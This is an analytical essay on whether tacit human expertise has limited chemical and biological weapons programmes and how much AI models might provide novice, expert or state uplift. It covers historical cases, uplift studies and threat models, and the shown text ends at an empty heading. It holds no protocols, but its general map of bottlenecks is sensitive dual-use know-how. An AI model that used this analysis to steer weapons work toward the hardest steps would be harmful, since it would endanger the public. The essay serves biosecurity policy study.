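# Human expertise and AI assistance as limits on chemical and biological weapons

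## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Chemical weapons kill or injure through the toxic properties of a chemical. Biological weapons spread disease-causing organisms, or toxins (poisons that living things make), to harm people, animals or plants. Scientists have published openly on the underlying chemistry and microbiology for decades, and much of that literature is now easy to find online. Yet few weapons programmes have succeeded. Carus (2018), in *Biological Weapons*, a set of slides from the US National Defense University, counts around two dozen countries that analysts believe ran a biological weapons programme during the previous hundred years. Most of these programmes were small and short, with unsophisticated results, and Carus credits only two countries with sophisticated capabilities.

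If a lack of information had been what held weapons programmes back, the spread of journals and then of the internet should have led to more weapons than it did. However, a small programme has not always failed, since some of the states on Carus's list wanted a means of sabotage or assassination, which does not require a large arsenal. The count of programmes is also uncertain, because small ones are hard to discover and many came to light only after they had ended. Several governments that wanted chemical weapons did get them in bulk. According to NACWC, India's national authority for the chemical weapons treaty, eight states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical warfare agents, all of which they have since destroyed. The scarcity of weapons is hardest to explain for biological weapons and for groups without state support.

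Predictions that technology would soon close the gap are also old. *De-skilling* is the claim that a new technology lets less skilled people do what once needed specialists. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2026) recounts in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that commentators have made this claim since the 1980s, about DNA synthesis, the gene-editing tool CRISPR and now AI. AI models differ from the earlier tools in that a person can describe a problem to a model and get an answer fitted to it. In 2025, several AI developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries.

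### Rival explanations

Six explanations for the thin record recur in the literature: too few skilled people, poor organisation, materials that are hard to get, lack of money, lack of intent, and fear of detection. The question is how much of the record the shortage of skilled people explains after accounting for the other five.

Experts consulted by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, for *Combating Terrorism* (1999) said that, apart from toxic industrial chemicals, most chemical and nearly all biological weapons take specialised knowledge to make and deliver. GAO also listed materials as an obstacle, so a group with the right people might still lack the right supplies.

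Organisation is harder to separate from skill. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argued in *Barriers to bioweapons*, based on the former American and Soviet biological programmes, that a state can gather the information and the experts and still fail, because success also depends on intangible factors. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) sort these factors into two groups in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, a set of reviews of her later book. The first is the immediate setting of the work, which covers how managers divide it, whether they rule by trust or fear, and whether specialists understand one another. The second is the wider setting, which includes foreign help, political priority and resources.

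Their comparison of the two superpowers is hard to reconcile with any single explanation. In the United States, poor coordination, repeated reorganisation and low priority left the biological programme weak. The Soviet programme suffered from rigid planning, scarcity, political interference and secrecy, to the point that staff faked results, yet it produced agents on a very large scale. Both countries had trained scientists and managed them badly. Skilled people may have been necessary in each case, but their presence does not explain the difference in results.

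Of the possible explanations for why few attacks have succeeded, intent is the one technical writers most easily forget. In *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014) list five "myths", including the assumption that terrorists want biological weapons for attacks with mass casualties. They use "myth" to mean a misleading assumption rather than a plain falsehood, and they do not argue that there is no threat. But if few groups have ever tried, we can infer little about how hard the task is from the low number of successes.

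Fear of detection works partly through the other factors. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that in Iraq, the Soviet Union and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, the mere prospect of an inspection or police activity could lead a programme to halt work, move equipment or destroy documents. Secrecy also makes it harder for people to learn, because managers who fear exposure keep colleagues apart. An apparent lack of skill may therefore be a result of hiding. Much of the argument that skill and organisation matter comes from this one scholar, whose interviews with participants in the Soviet and American programmes impressed her reviewers. Her evidence is unusually close to the laboratory work itself, but other researchers have had few chances to check it.

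### Knowledge, uplift and bottlenecks

*Explicit knowledge* is knowledge that can be written down, such as the contents of a scientific paper, a laboratory protocol or a model's answer. *Tacit knowledge* is skill and judgement gained by practice that are hard or impossible to put fully into words. A bread recipe is explicit knowledge, but a baker's ability to feel that the dough needs another minute is tacit, and the instruction "knead until smooth" conveys it poorly.

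Laboratory work has many examples of this. Jefferson and colleagues describe amateur biologists in Manchester who set out to compare a home-made machine for copying DNA with commercial ones. The hardest part was using a micropipette, the hand tool that measures out very small volumes of liquid, and the more practised members said the proper technique had taken them weeks to learn. Written protocols also leave out a good deal because scientists usually modify a protocol when they use it and rarely record the changes, a point Eden and colleagues take from the book under review.

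*Communal knowledge* is know-how that a working team holds as a whole and that no single member fully has. A string quartet that has played together for ten years keeps time in a way that none of the four could explain or take alone to another group, and if the quartet breaks up, most of that ability is lost. Theorists disagree about whether a written answer, from a model or anyone else, can substitute for tacit or communal knowledge.

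*Uplift* means how much better a person does a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet. A model that explains perfectly how to make a soufflé gives a cook no uplift if an easily found cookery site would have helped as much. Researchers measure uplift by comparing people who have a model and the internet with a similar group who have only the internet. They can report the result as a ratio or a difference, which can give different impressions. Suppose 2 cooks in 100 succeed with the internet alone and 4 in 100 succeed when they also have a model. The model has doubled the success rate, which is an increase of two percentage points, and 96 in 100 cooks still fail.

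*Novice uplift* is uplift for people with little or no relevant training, and *expert uplift* is uplift for people already trained in the field or a closely related one. A model might teach novices basic techniques, while experts need different help and can quickly tell when the advice is wrong. Bengio and colleagues describe a continuing debate over which group AI mainly helps. The answer affects policy because novices are far more numerous, but experts start far closer to being able to make a weapon.

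Neither "novice" nor "expert" is a precise label. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) defines novices as people with little to no experience of complex biological experiments, and one of its two groups came from subjects such as English and philosophy. The participants in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) had minimal laboratory experience, but half of them came from biological fields. According to a George Mason University summary of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's views (2024), even a thorough command of the civilian uses of biological agents does not easily turn into skill with weapons, so an expert in vaccines is not necessarily an expert in weapons.

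A *bottleneck* is the requirement that most limits success, so easing the others changes little. For example, a restaurant with one small oven gains almost nothing from a third chef. A technology that supplies skill could change a great deal if skilled people were the bottleneck in past weapons programmes, but it would change much less if the bottleneck was materials or intent. Easing one bottleneck can also make another requirement the main limit. Once the restaurant buys a second oven, it may have too few waiters to serve the extra food.

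When every step of a task must succeed, help with one step can still leave the whole task likely to fail. Suppose a dinner has four courses, each with an independent one-in-two chance of coming out well. The whole dinner succeeds one time in sixteen (½ × ½ × ½ × ½). A model that made one course certain to succeed would double the chance to one in eight, but the dinner would still fail seven times out of eight. Real steps are seldom independent, since a capable team tends to do well at all of them, but the example shows why people can agree about a model's abilities and disagree about the danger.

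### From agent to weapon

Chemical and biological weapons require different skills. Making a chemical agent takes chemistry and, for larger amounts, chemical engineering, and the product can poison the people who make it. Ordinary industry uses similar skills, which helps explain how states came to hold tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical agents. Most biological agents are alive, so the people who work with them must keep them healthy and uncontaminated. These organisms can also respond to small changes in their surroundings that nobody noticed or wrote down. Chemistry also involves tacit knowledge, but biological work usually depends more on practised judgement. The experts GAO consulted made the same distinction, saying "most" of chemical weapons and "nearly all" of biological ones.

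Toxins sit on the border. They are chemicals that come from living things, and as OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains, they fall under both of the treaties that ban these weapons. (OPCW, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, oversees the chemical treaty.)

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its members to develop, make, obtain, keep, pass on or use weapons based on organisms or toxins. It has 190 member states, according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, imposes a similar ban on chemical weapons and backs it with inspections of the chemical industry. It has 193 parties, according to the magazine Chemistry World.

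A biological weapon generally has two parts, an agent prepared for use as a weapon and a mechanism to deliver it, according to *Biological weapons* by the UN disarmament office, UNODA. Someone who has made only a dangerous agent therefore does not have a weapon. The path to a weapon has four broad stages, each calling for different people: acquire, produce, scale up and deliver. Someone who can make a small amount of an agent may not know how to make a large amount, and delivery raises problems of transport and timing that skill in production does not solve. Agents can also fail between stages, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes of both the American and the Soviet biological programmes. She criticises current assessments of AI for looking mostly at the first stage, the design of an agent, and neglecting the rest.

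A state or group can break the law on chemical or biological weapons while still far from being able to use one. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, each component of a chemical weapon counts as a chemical weapon, even when stored separately, and so does a toxic chemical unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention, as quoted in UNRCPD's *Biological Weapons*, likewise lists agents separately from the equipment meant to deliver them. Such broad definitions are sensible in a ban because they let governments act before a weapon works, but they make a list of violators a poor guide to who had the skill to make a working weapon.

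### The evidence and its weak points

Histories of past programmes are the only evidence about people who tried to build these weapons. Few exist, and governments keep part of the record secret. Failures may also leave less evidence than successes, because a small group that gave up after a year has no archive or defectors.

Surveys of weapons scientists provide another body of evidence. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, researchers asked former weapons scientists whether they would take their skills abroad. These surveys record only what scientists say they would do. A scientist may have good reason to hide an interest in foreign work, and one who admits to it may never go.

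Tests of AI assistance are newer and better controlled, but nobody can run them on the real task. Such a study might break the law or one of the two conventions, and its results might be dangerous to publish. Researchers therefore use what Bengio and colleagues call "benign proxy tasks", harmless procedures that resemble the worrying ones, though imperfectly. Written tests capture little of the manual skill required. Laboratory trials come closer but still simplify the task. Hong and colleagues gave their participants a fully equipped laboratory, which made the task easier than it would be for a clandestine group that had to find or build one. They also had participants work alone, which made it harder, since such a group could work together. No one knows how far these two effects cancel out. Results also age quickly, and that trial used the models available in the summer of 2025. Chemical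 risks have been tested less than biological ones.

Reports of actual use come mostly from the AI companies, which hold the records of what people asked their models. Each company decides which cases to publish and in how much detail. It may want to seem vigilant or to play down what its product did, and outsiders can rarely check its account against the conversations.

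## Theory: what tacit knowledge is and whether text can replace it

If past weapons programmes failed because they lacked skill that nobody could write down, an AI that produces text should not be able to supply it. But "could not write down" is imprecise, and the scholars who developed the idea of tacit knowledge have used it to cover several different things.

### Polanyi and the laser builders

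Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had emigrated to Britain, put forward the idea of tacit knowledge in the mid-twentieth century and summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". According to Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in a CIA journal, his purpose was partly political. Polanyi believed that Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union had endangered the freedom of science, and he was alarmed that some scientists in Britain wanted the state to plan research there too. If the knowledge behind good research is personal, the state cannot take possession of it, and scientists should run their own affairs. That argument only requires tacit knowledge to be hard to get from documents, while later claims about weapons also depend on it being rare and slow to learn.

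In *The TEA Set* (1974), Harry Collins, a sociologist then at the University of Bath, studied physicists who were trying to copy the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and he interviewed people at each. He later interviewed people at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had come. The laser suited the study because anyone could see whether a copy worked.

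Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and the literature was by then considerable. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or hired someone from it. Even those who visited often failed at first, because their hosts did not know which features of their own machine mattered. A physicist at the Canadian laboratory could tell only from previous experience that another group's laser worked because of an electrical property of its transformer that people then thought insignificant.

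Some of the difficulty of building a working laser from the articles came from secrecy and bad advice rather than the limits of language. Some physicists held information back. One told Collins that an article always contains enough to show that its authors have done the thing, but never enough for anyone else to do it. Some of the expert advice was also wrong. One source laboratory gave others the impression that they had to machine the electrodes to very fine tolerances, which one British group found impossible. Another British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

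Collins qualified his result. He allowed that someone might reinvent the laser without reading anything, and he noted that one British and one French laboratory had been no more than six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version. He also mentioned a new article that was detailed enough to list manufacturers' part numbers. An American group was building from it, but had first phoned the authors. Collins has since recalled that he had never heard of tacit knowledge when he wrote the study and that a referee supplied the term, so he had not set out to find it. The study is good evidence that experts needed contact with other experts, but its subjects were all trained physicists working on one device, so it contains no evidence about novices.

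### Three kinds of unwritten knowledge

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins (2010) later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. *Relational* tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort. *Somatic* tacit knowledge is what we can do with our bodies but cannot explain, such as balancing on a bicycle. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a whole society, as the rules of a language do. Riding a bicycle in traffic takes both somatic and collective knowledge, because the rider must stay upright and understand how other people behave. Collective knowledge in this sense is broader than the communal knowledge of a laboratory team.

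How much text can help depends on the kind of tacit knowledge. A fuller document can supply relational knowledge, and a model may do so better because readers can ask it about what a document left out. Text cannot give anyone somatic skill, but it can save learners time by describing what to practise. People gain collective and communal knowledge mainly by working among those who have it.

Some of the tacit knowledge Collins found in 1971 was plainly relational, since the details that physicists withheld would have fitted in a letter. But no author could have written about the transformer before somebody noticed that it mattered. Afterwards, one sentence was enough. Knowledge can therefore be tacit one year and explicit the next. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, two researchers at the University of Edinburgh, allowed for this by defining tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been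 (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", as quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*. Much of the dispute over AI is about whether such knowledge cannot be put into words or simply has not been yet.

### Could the world forget how to build a bomb?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) applied the idea to nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They argued that if design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, the weapons would in an important, though qualified, sense have been uninvented, contrary to the common view that this is impossible. Textbook physics would survive, but anyone who wanted a bomb would have to repeat something like the original process of invention.

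They set out the evidence for general readers in a newspaper article the same year. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, expected the design to be easy once they had the nuclear material, but the laboratory at Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff. In 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb. Soviet physicists, who were among the best in Europe, still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that much of that effort went into producing plutonium in a country wrecked by war, so the four years do not measure the difficulty of design alone. Britain is in some ways the better case. Several of its scientists had worked on the American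 bomb in person, but they did not bring the whole team's knowledge home with them, and Britain still took longer than the original project and ended up with a noticeably different design.

Other nuclear evidence is mixed. Dennis recounts that Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, had all the written knowledge of the first, Los Alamos, but its first two tests failed. Its designers were deliberately trying to build something unlike the Los Alamos weapons, however, so the failures are weak evidence about whether written knowledge is enough to copy a weapon. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes Livermore's later Nth Country Experiment. The laboratory chose three young physicists because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, gave them only unclassified sources and asked for a credible design, which they produced. The experiment suggests that capable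 newcomers, in this case physicists with doctorates, can complete the design stage by reading, but they did not have to build anything, so it did not test the later stages.

MacKenzie and Spinardi cautioned that their research did not rule out the possibility that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude device reasonably quickly. Later writers on biological weapons sometimes omit this caveat. Dennis similarly concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably does not stop a programme, but leads to more early failures, higher costs and delays.

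He also points out that equipment can replace skill. When the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method for copying DNA, was new, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Laboratories now buy a machine and train people to use it. This de-skilling shows that tacit knowledge is not always a lasting barrier, but the change took years of standardisation and demand from industry.

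### Knowledge in people, teams and organisations

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley built the fullest account of tacit knowledge in biological weapons work in her 2012 article and a 2014 book, *Barriers to Bioweapons*. She applied it to AI in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. In her account, know-how is held in several separate "reservoirs". Individuals hold personal knowledge, some of it unconscious, which they pass on by working side by side for a long time, often without either person noticing. Teams hold communal knowledge. Organisations hold a third kind in their culture and division of work, which can help people learn from one another or prevent it. No single person can have all of this knowledge, so hiring even several experts brings in only part of it.

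She draws two consequences from this that bear on AI. First, a protocol records what worked in one laboratory, with its water, equipment, supplies and staff, and people elsewhere have to adapt it. Her main example is the transfer of Soviet anthrax production to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, which took years even though the staff there had extensive protocols. Second, skill fades when people stop practising it or when the team that held it breaks up, even though the documents last. This second point is the uninvention argument applied to a single laboratory.

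In a Hear This Idea podcast interview, *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that in biology, skill with one organism helps little with another, so a group that fails with one agent and switches to a second starts again almost from nothing. Veterans of the American programme told her it took them about two decades to feel they knew their agents well enough to use them as weapons. The programme had recruited from leading universities, so a shortage of able scientists cannot explain the delay.

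In the same interview, she describes asking a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon. He said it would be easy. She then asked him to go through the work stage by stage, and at each stage he thought of something else the group would have to know, until he conceded that it was not so simple. American veterans did the same. The exchange suggests that experts overlook their own skill, as a theory of tacit knowledge would predict. It is weaker evidence that the work is difficult, because listing obstacles one by one probably makes any task seem harder.

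Kathleen Vogel, whom Eden and colleagues describe as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's closest collaborator, reached similar conclusions in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013). Vogel criticises assessments of biological weapons threats that count materials and technologies but leave out the social setting in which people make them work. Because the two have published together, their agreement should count for less than that of two independent researchers.

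The theory implies that an AI model's answer, however detailed, is explicit knowledge and so helps the user no more than a good protocol would. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that models may help experts diagnose problems, but those experts would still have to test the advice at the bench. In her 2014 book, she made the same objection to enthusiasts who treated earlier machines as black boxes that anyone could operate. Those machines automated only part of a task and made errors that users had to be able to recognise.

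*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery (2026)* argues that people gain unwritten expertise by doing, so the published writing that models learn from does not contain it. The paper also warns that a world that handed its research to machines would eventually stop producing human experts, which is de-skilling in an older sense. The argument about training text holds for somatic skill but is less secure for relational knowledge, because what one author leaves out another may mention in a thesis or a forum post, and a model trained on all of them may put the pieces together.

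### The case that words are enough

Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the American research institute RAND, that safety assessments have created a false sense of security by relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary by a writer at the University of Virginia, sets out their reasoning. Brent and McKelvey define tacit knowledge as knowledge relevant to a technical project that people cannot easily put into words, and say it stops being tacit once somebody does. They then break the supposed barrier down into separate capabilities, which they call "elements of success", and argue that a person or a model could give spoken or written guidance on each.

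Brent and McKelvey's main historical case is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out a bombing in 2011. With no real scientific training, he worked alone, relied heavily on online sources, completed difficult chemical syntheses and built a working bomb. They stress that he had to choose between alternatives under practical constraints and solve one unexpected problem after another, not just follow instructions, which, according to the theory of tacit knowledge, requires training. They judge that his work was easily more complex than the laboratory manipulations used in work with animal viruses.

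Brent and McKelvey also talked to three AI models from 2024 about one test case in virology and concluded that the models gave accurate guidance from start to finish. Models have improved a lot since then, so if the conclusion was right, the case for it is probably stronger now. But they assessed the guidance themselves, and no novice tried to carry it out. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley could accept the result, since she never doubted that explicit knowledge was available.

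In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (October 2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, accept that some tacit knowledge is a real obstacle. They object to using one term for skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. Manual techniques such as pipetting take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it. Learning to run a protocol in the right order and on time, or to recognise common failures, takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a protocol to a new laboratory takes months to years. Only learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years in every case, and they think the academic literature is often really about this expert judgement.

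They then claim that the simplest routes to biological harm need only the basic skills. To show how common these skills are, they cite the 131,500 biology degrees that American institutions awarded in 2022, the 7,500 students a year who enter iGEM (an international competition in engineering biology), and teenagers who have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. They add that training materials are easy to find and that many protocols tolerate a fair amount of error.

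These numbers show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but most of these people learned from teachers, in equipped laboratories and with no need to hide. The figures therefore do not measure how quickly someone would learn alone. The SecureBio scientists also have about sixty years of combined laboratory experience, and people who have had a skill for a long time are poor judges of how hard it was to learn. The same problem applies to the veterans who first answered that a weapon would be easy.

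Still, their ladder of skills exposes a weakness in the other camp's examples. The weeks that the Manchester amateurs spent on the micropipette are often cited to illustrate tacit knowledge, but they match SecureBio's own figure for learning without supervision. The same few weeks can therefore be read as evidence of a barrier or of a skill that can be learned quickly.

### Does an explosive carry over to biology?

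Breivik's case shows that some hard chemistry can be done without formal training, and that a determined person can replace a teacher with trial and error. It doesn't show how often such people succeed, because Brent and McKelvey chose the case for its outcome. Others may have tried something similar, failed, and left no record.

Complexity is also probably the wrong thing to compare. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley claims that biology is hard because living material is so sensitive that someone can repeat the same steps and get a different result, not because it has many steps. A chemical synthesis may therefore be more predictable than biological work with fewer steps. Brent and McKelvey would need to show that Breivik's kind of trial and error works when the material is inconsistent. Amateur biology projects are better evidence for that than Breivik's bombing, but most of them have been simple.

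Breivik taught himself with the internet of 2011, so his case does not show how much an AI model would have added. If people like him can already teach themselves, then tacit knowledge was never as strong a barrier as the theory holds, and such attacks are rare more for lack of intent than for lack of skill. Brent and McKelvey can answer that a model would help many people who are less persistent than Breivik. That is plausible, but a historical case cannot settle it.

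### Does a state arsenal carry over to a small attack?

Most of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence comes from governments that wanted large quantities of weapons that would survive storage and work reliably for soldiers. The American veterans' two decades were the time it took to reach that standard. A small group may not care about reliability or storage, and it may accept a failed attempt. MacKenzie and Spinardi's caveat about the crude device applies at least as strongly here.

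However, her theory does not depend only on scale. A small group still has to adapt written procedures to its own laboratory, and it has fewer people who might have the missing skill. It must also hide, which limits whom it can ask for help. We can probably learn little from the state programmes about the minimum skill a small attack requires, and rather more about how often work goes wrong when people follow written instructions at a new site. Claims that a small group would need anything like the Soviet range of specialists go beyond the evidence. SecureBio's claim that foundational skills are enough fits at least one small attack. In 1984 the Rajneeshees, a religious group in Oregon, grew *Salmonella* bacteria and contaminated salad bars with them, making 751 people ill. Nobody died, so the case does not show that the same skills would be enough for an attack that kills many people.

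### Can a user who needs advice tell when it is wrong?

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's most specific objection to AI is that people without training cannot judge its advice. She cites recent experiments in which AI-generated protocols and troubleshooting instructions contained critical errors that a non-expert would miss.

A made-up example shows how much catching errors could matter. Suppose that a model advises an inexperienced baker on a wedding cake with twenty steps and is right about each step 95 times in 100, independently of the others. The chance that all twenty pieces of advice are right is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent. A more experienced baker who catches half of the errors faces an error rate of 2.5 per cent per step, which raises the chance of completing all twenty steps without an error to about 60 per cent. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos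 and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) similarly suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they ask more precise questions and can evaluate the answers. The objection would be weaker if the model were right 99.5 times in 100, because even the inexperienced baker would then have about a 90 per cent chance of making no errors.

Users can also test advice by trying it. Breivik corrected his mistakes without an expert beside him, and Collins's physicists knew they had succeeded when the laser fired. Trial and error works well when failure is obvious and comes quickly, but badly when a wrong result looks right or a failure has many possible causes. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's description of biological work suggests that both problems are common there. Models may help with these problems. Bengio and colleagues report that some can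 now give tailored advice in real time over video and audio, and that AI can supply some kinds of tacit knowledge. A model that watches someone work could detect a clumsy movement that the person would never have thought to describe, much as a colleague at the next bench could, provided it interpreted what it saw correctly.

### Where the two sides expect different results

The results so far do not settle the dispute. Zhang and colleagues conclude from computer-based tasks that models may be lowering the barrier of expertise and tacit skill, while a trial with 153 novices at the bench found no significant gain in completed tasks from using mid-2025 models. Someone who believes in tacit knowledge would expect this split, but a sceptic can reply that the models were old and the training was short. Both sides can also explain almost any single case after the fact. One can say that a group that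 succeeded must have had the tacit skill, or that a step a model explained well was never tacit. Eden and colleagues raised a version of this problem about gene editing in 2016, when they asked whether Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's claims would still hold with the new technique and how anyone would know.

The two sides could test their disagreement by looking for observations on which they would make different predictions beforehand. Pipetting would be a poor test because everyone agrees that a novice can learn it. A more informative test would give novices several months with harmless organisms, a good model and no teacher, and observe how they handle a failure that no manual describes. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's theory predicts that most would be stuck, while Brent and McKelvey's argument predicts that many would solve the problem by discussing it with the model. SecureBio's ladder puts this kind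 of troubleshooting at the top, so Jia and colleagues might agree with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley about the result and still deny that a dangerous outcome depends on this skill.

Researchers could also keep the people, the laboratory and the tasks the same and change only the model. If the missing knowledge is mostly relational, success in the laboratory should keep rising as the model's answers improve. If it is mostly somatic or communal, success in the laboratory should level off even as scores on written tests keep rising.

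Drug and vaccine makers may offer the best evidence about teams, because they move production between sites for legitimate reasons. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account implies that a competent team with complete records, video and a current AI model, but no visit from the people who developed the process, would face long delays and make a product that differs from the original. If such transfers began to work at the first or second attempt, that would be strong evidence against her account. She has asked for roughly this kind of research, in which institutions such as the US National Academies would study what working scientists can and cannot do with AI tools in real experiments.

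## Threat models: how AI assistance could change who can build a weapon

The danger of an AI model's laboratory advice depends partly on who receives it, because a lone amateur and a government laboratory lack different things. A *threat model* describes who might cause a harm, the broad steps they would take, and what stands in their way. For chemical and biological weapons, a useful threat model also specifies which shortage of human expertise AI would relieve. Writers on the subject make four distinct claims about that shortage, and evidence against one may not refute the others.

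### Four claims about what AI supplies

The most familiar claim is that AI turns novices into competent workers. Brent and McKelvey argue for it, and the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI each have a safety threshold based on it. It assumes that some people want a weapon and could get the materials, but lack ordinary technical competence. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that non-experts would probably need substantial guidance over weeks or months. The claim would be hard to maintain if novices who used current models for that long completed no more laboratory tasks than novices with only the internet. The trial of 153 novices is evidence against it for mid-2025 models. Histories of amateur groups that failed despite having competent members would also count against it, because they would suggest that the groups lacked something other than competence.

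People who already have scientific training face a narrower problem, which is getting the right mix of specialists in one place. A group might have a good microbiologist but no engineer, for example. Chan and colleagues suggest that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists in the field itself mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. The first claim assumes that skill carries over from one field to the next, so that the scientist brings sound laboratory habits and the model supplies the rest. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that skill with one organism helps little with another casts doubt on that assumption. Researchers could test the claim by giving trained scientists a harmless task outside their own field, half of them with a model and half with only the internet. If the two groups did equally well, that would suggest the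 model does no more than the internet to fill these gaps.

A third claim is that AI could help experts and states do what few people, or nobody, can do now. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, calls this raising the "ceiling of harm" and distinguishes it from lowering the barriers to entry. AI can lower barriers without advancing biology, by giving more people access to existing abilities. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*, about one of its 2026 models, warns that frontier models could accelerate state weapons programmes, and cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably have such programmes. Chan and colleagues expect states to gain less in relative terms, because they start from a high level. But a modest gain could matter more in absolute terms for a state, which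 has the specialists, data and laboratories to use it.

There is still little evidence on whether AI raises the ceiling on what specialists can build. Researchers have used AI to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. Some outperformed existing viruses of the same family, according to an interview by Wiblin (2026) with Richard Moulange, a biosecurity specialist then at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. However, Chan and colleagues also describe later work in which the viable designs stayed close to known sequences, and they found no published study showing that a new human pathogen designed by AI worked. The claim that AI raises the ceiling would weaken if specialists using the best models kept producing only what specialists could produce without them. It would also matter less if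 states' weapons programmes fail mostly because of bad management, which better science would not fix.

The last claim is that AI replaces staff, so a programme needs fewer recruits and risks fewer leaks. The Frontier Model Forum warns that sophisticated actors may want AI agents (systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks using other software) that leave fewer opportunities for detection. Here the programme lacks people who are willing and trustworthy as well as able. A group may know which specialist it needs but not dare to approach one. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) cites a study in which lone terrorists went an average of 1,900 days between their first preparatory act and their arrest, compared with 370 days for groups. This fits the idea that small numbers of people are harder to detect, although the lone terrorists may have done little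 during much of that time.

Agents do not remove the need for physical work, and a model may not replace a team's shared knowledge. Laboratory robots could take over some of the physical work. Chan and colleagues describe one system, BioMARS, that carried out routine cell culture about as well as people. The claim that agents lower the risk of discovery by letting groups use fewer people would be weaker if groups that used agents kept as many members as before, or if police usually discovered plots through purchases or accidents rather than through members who talked. Using a company's model can also expose a project. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026).

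### A worked example with invented numbers

The earlier example of a four-course dinner gave every course the same chance of success. When the chances differ, it matters which requirement the help is for. Suppose a project has four independent requirements, A, B, C and D, so the overall chance of success is again the product of the four chances. The numbers below are invented and do not describe any real weapon.

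| Change | A | B | C | D | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.009 |
| Help makes A certain | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.010 |
| Help doubles B | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.018 |
| One skilled recruit doubles B and C | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.036 |

Perfect help with A hardly changes the overall chance of success, because the group would nearly always have managed A anyway. How much help with a step can add depends on its headroom, the distance between the group's present chance of completing it and certainty. Perfect help could multiply the overall chance by only 1.1 for A, but by 2 for D, 5 for C and 10 for B. A model could therefore score almost perfectly on tests of A and add almost nothing to the danger, while a mediocre model that raised the chance of completing B from 0.1 to 0.2 would double the overall chance.

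The recruit raises the overall chance by more than the sum of the separate improvements. Doubling B or C alone adds 0.009, but doubling both adds 0.027. Studies that test AI help on one task at a time can miss this effect. A model may have the same effect as the recruit if it can advise on B and C equally well, but it may help with neither if both depend on manual skill that it cannot convey.

### What the multiplication leaves out

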